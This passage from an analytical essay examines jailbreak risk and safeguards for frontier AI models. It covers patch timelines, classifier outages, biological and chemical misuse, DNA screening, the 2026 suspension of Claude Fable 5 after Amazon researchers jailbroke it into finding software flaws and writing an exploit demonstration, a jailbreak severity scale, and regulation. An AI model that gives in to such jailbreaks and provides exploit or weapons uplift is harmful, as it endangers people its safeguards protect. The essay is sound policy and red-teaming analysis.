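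Fixing jailbreaks could make the biggest difference, because the attacker would have to keep finding new ones. If the developer fixed each jailbreak after a week and the attacker needed ten hours to find another, the attacker would spend 260 hours on jailbreaking during a six-month project, a quarter of the working time. If each fix took a month, the total would be 60 hours. Later jailbreaks might also take longer to find, since Anthropic says that many exploit overlapping weaknesses and that fixing one may close others.

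OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks that the UK institute found in ChatGPT agent, and by February Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of the universal attacks it knew about. Anthropic said its fixes had taken longer than it had hoped, but didn't say how long. In 2025 it had forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of no such jailbreaks in the six months or more before the February report, so the forecast had held.

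The forecast looks worse once it includes classifier failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an output classifier outage that let harmful requests get answers worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available. It expected such outages to be rare, but its biological classifiers were off for contractors at the time. The February report describes regular checks that three of Anthropic's platforms blocked the same test prompts, but they evidently didn't cover the contractors' platforms.

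The ten-hours objection is therefore convincing for a skilled group that can avoid detection and replace a jailbreak when it stops working, but much less convincing for a novice facing one of the best-defended models. Repeating the UK institute's timed tests with novices, while the developer bans accounts and fixes weaknesses as usual, would help show how large that difference is.

### Whether jailbreaks are the main biological risk

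Sørensen (2026) argues in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that developers put too much effort into stopping novices because novices are the easiest group to test. The essay responds to Denmark's 2026 national assessment of biological threats, which found that AI gives people without professional training only a limited advantage but gives competent people a significant one. A trained scientist doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can ask a hundred ordinary questions about proteins or purification without revealing any harmful purpose.

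Three of Anthropic's five biology cases fit this description. As of February, the company had not extended its strongest classifiers to all the research that might help a well-resourced team develop new weapons. It doubted that the benefits of doing so would outweigh the harm to beneficial biology.

Sørensen draws evidence about novices from two historical cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and all of them failed. Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons and a budget of more than $10 million a year, but never produced a usable biological weapon. Sørensen concludes that neither group failed for lack of information.

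That conclusion is slightly too strong. Both groups worked without today's models, and some of the cult's failures were technical mistakes that a good adviser might have caught. The Danish assessment's caution about chatbots also rests partly on studies from 2023 and 2024, which Sørensen agrees are old.

The same history suggests that chemical weapons are different. Aum Shinrikyo switched to them and attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Islamic State carried out dozens of chemical attacks. If groups can already succeed without AI, a model may add less to their chances, but those chances are higher to begin with. An estimate for biological weapons therefore can't simply be reused for chemical ones.

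Controls on materials work whether or not the attacker used a jailbreak. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, which could stop a trained scientist or the user of an open-weight model as well as a novice. Sørensen notes that this screening is currently voluntary and has let suspicious test orders through. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz showed that protein-design software could produce altered versions of known toxins that the screening tools missed. The team gave the companies fixes before publishing. People could also avoid suppliers that screen orders by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories.

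Clymer and colleagues note that their formula can represent such measures as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. In the fourth row of the worked example, perfect safeguards on the stronger model would lower the average only from 2.2% to 2%, because everyone would use the weaker one. Controls that halved every attacker's chance of success would lower it to 1.1%. Nobody knows whether real controls could achieve that, but the comparison shows why such controls become more valuable as weakly protected models improve.

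Laws can also regulate scientists directly. Denmark requires researchers who develop certain dual-use techniques to ask the authorities whether they need a licence. This wouldn't stop someone who hides their work, but it gives the authorities a way to intervene that doesn't depend on a chatbot refusing to help.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government had to decide how dangerous a jailbreak was, without an agreed way to measure the danger. The case concerned cyber misuse, not biology or chemistry.

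On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted them that evening or the next morning.

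On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the US. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

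Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask. She thought the government's response was out of proportion.

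A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the suspension would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it. An official said that other models did not reach the level of ability that made Mythos a national security threat. The official's claim is a reason to worry about what a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos-level abilities might do, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak unlocked them.

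The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Fixing the jailbreak took less than three weeks, but Anthropic was under unusual pressure and had help from the government and Amazon. It would be risky to assume that a biological jailbreak nobody had publicised would be fixed as quickly.

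### A scale for jailbreak severity

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. A jailbreak's total score on four questions determines its level.

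| Part of the score | Question | Closest input in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools? | Uplift |
| Breadth | How many different tasks does it work on? | Number of answers one jailbreak can provide |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn it into an attack? | Time spent getting past safeguards |
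| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Share of attackers who can use it |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is CJS-0, regardless of the other answers. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but it would count as CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

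The Amazon jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, would probably also score at or near zero for capability gain. Anthropic therefore has an interest in a scale that makes capability gain the deciding factor, although the principle is sound. The worked example applies the same principle by comparing a model's help with what attackers could get elsewhere.

Adding the scores is harder to defend. The safety case multiplies its main inputs, so a very small uplift keeps the risk low however many people can use the jailbreak. If the scores are added, a widely known jailbreak with a small uplift could outrank a secret one with a large uplift. Anthropic can raise the final level when the score seems too low, for instance when a weakness will take a long time to fix, but can't lower the level.

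A biological version should probably give more weight to breadth. Capability gain would be harder to score, because nobody should test a weapons procedure to see whether it works.

### What the law requires

The UK institute's five steps are recommendations. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US government's standards agency, includes advice on chemical and biological misuse, but it is also guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

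The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. It doesn't specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand or set a maximum attack success rate, so two developers could both test their models and reach very different levels of protection.

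The order against Fable 5 was a binding export control, which regulates who may receive a technology rather than how well its safeguards must work. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would now need to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic has since promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic says strong regulation should make such rules legally binding on every leading developer.
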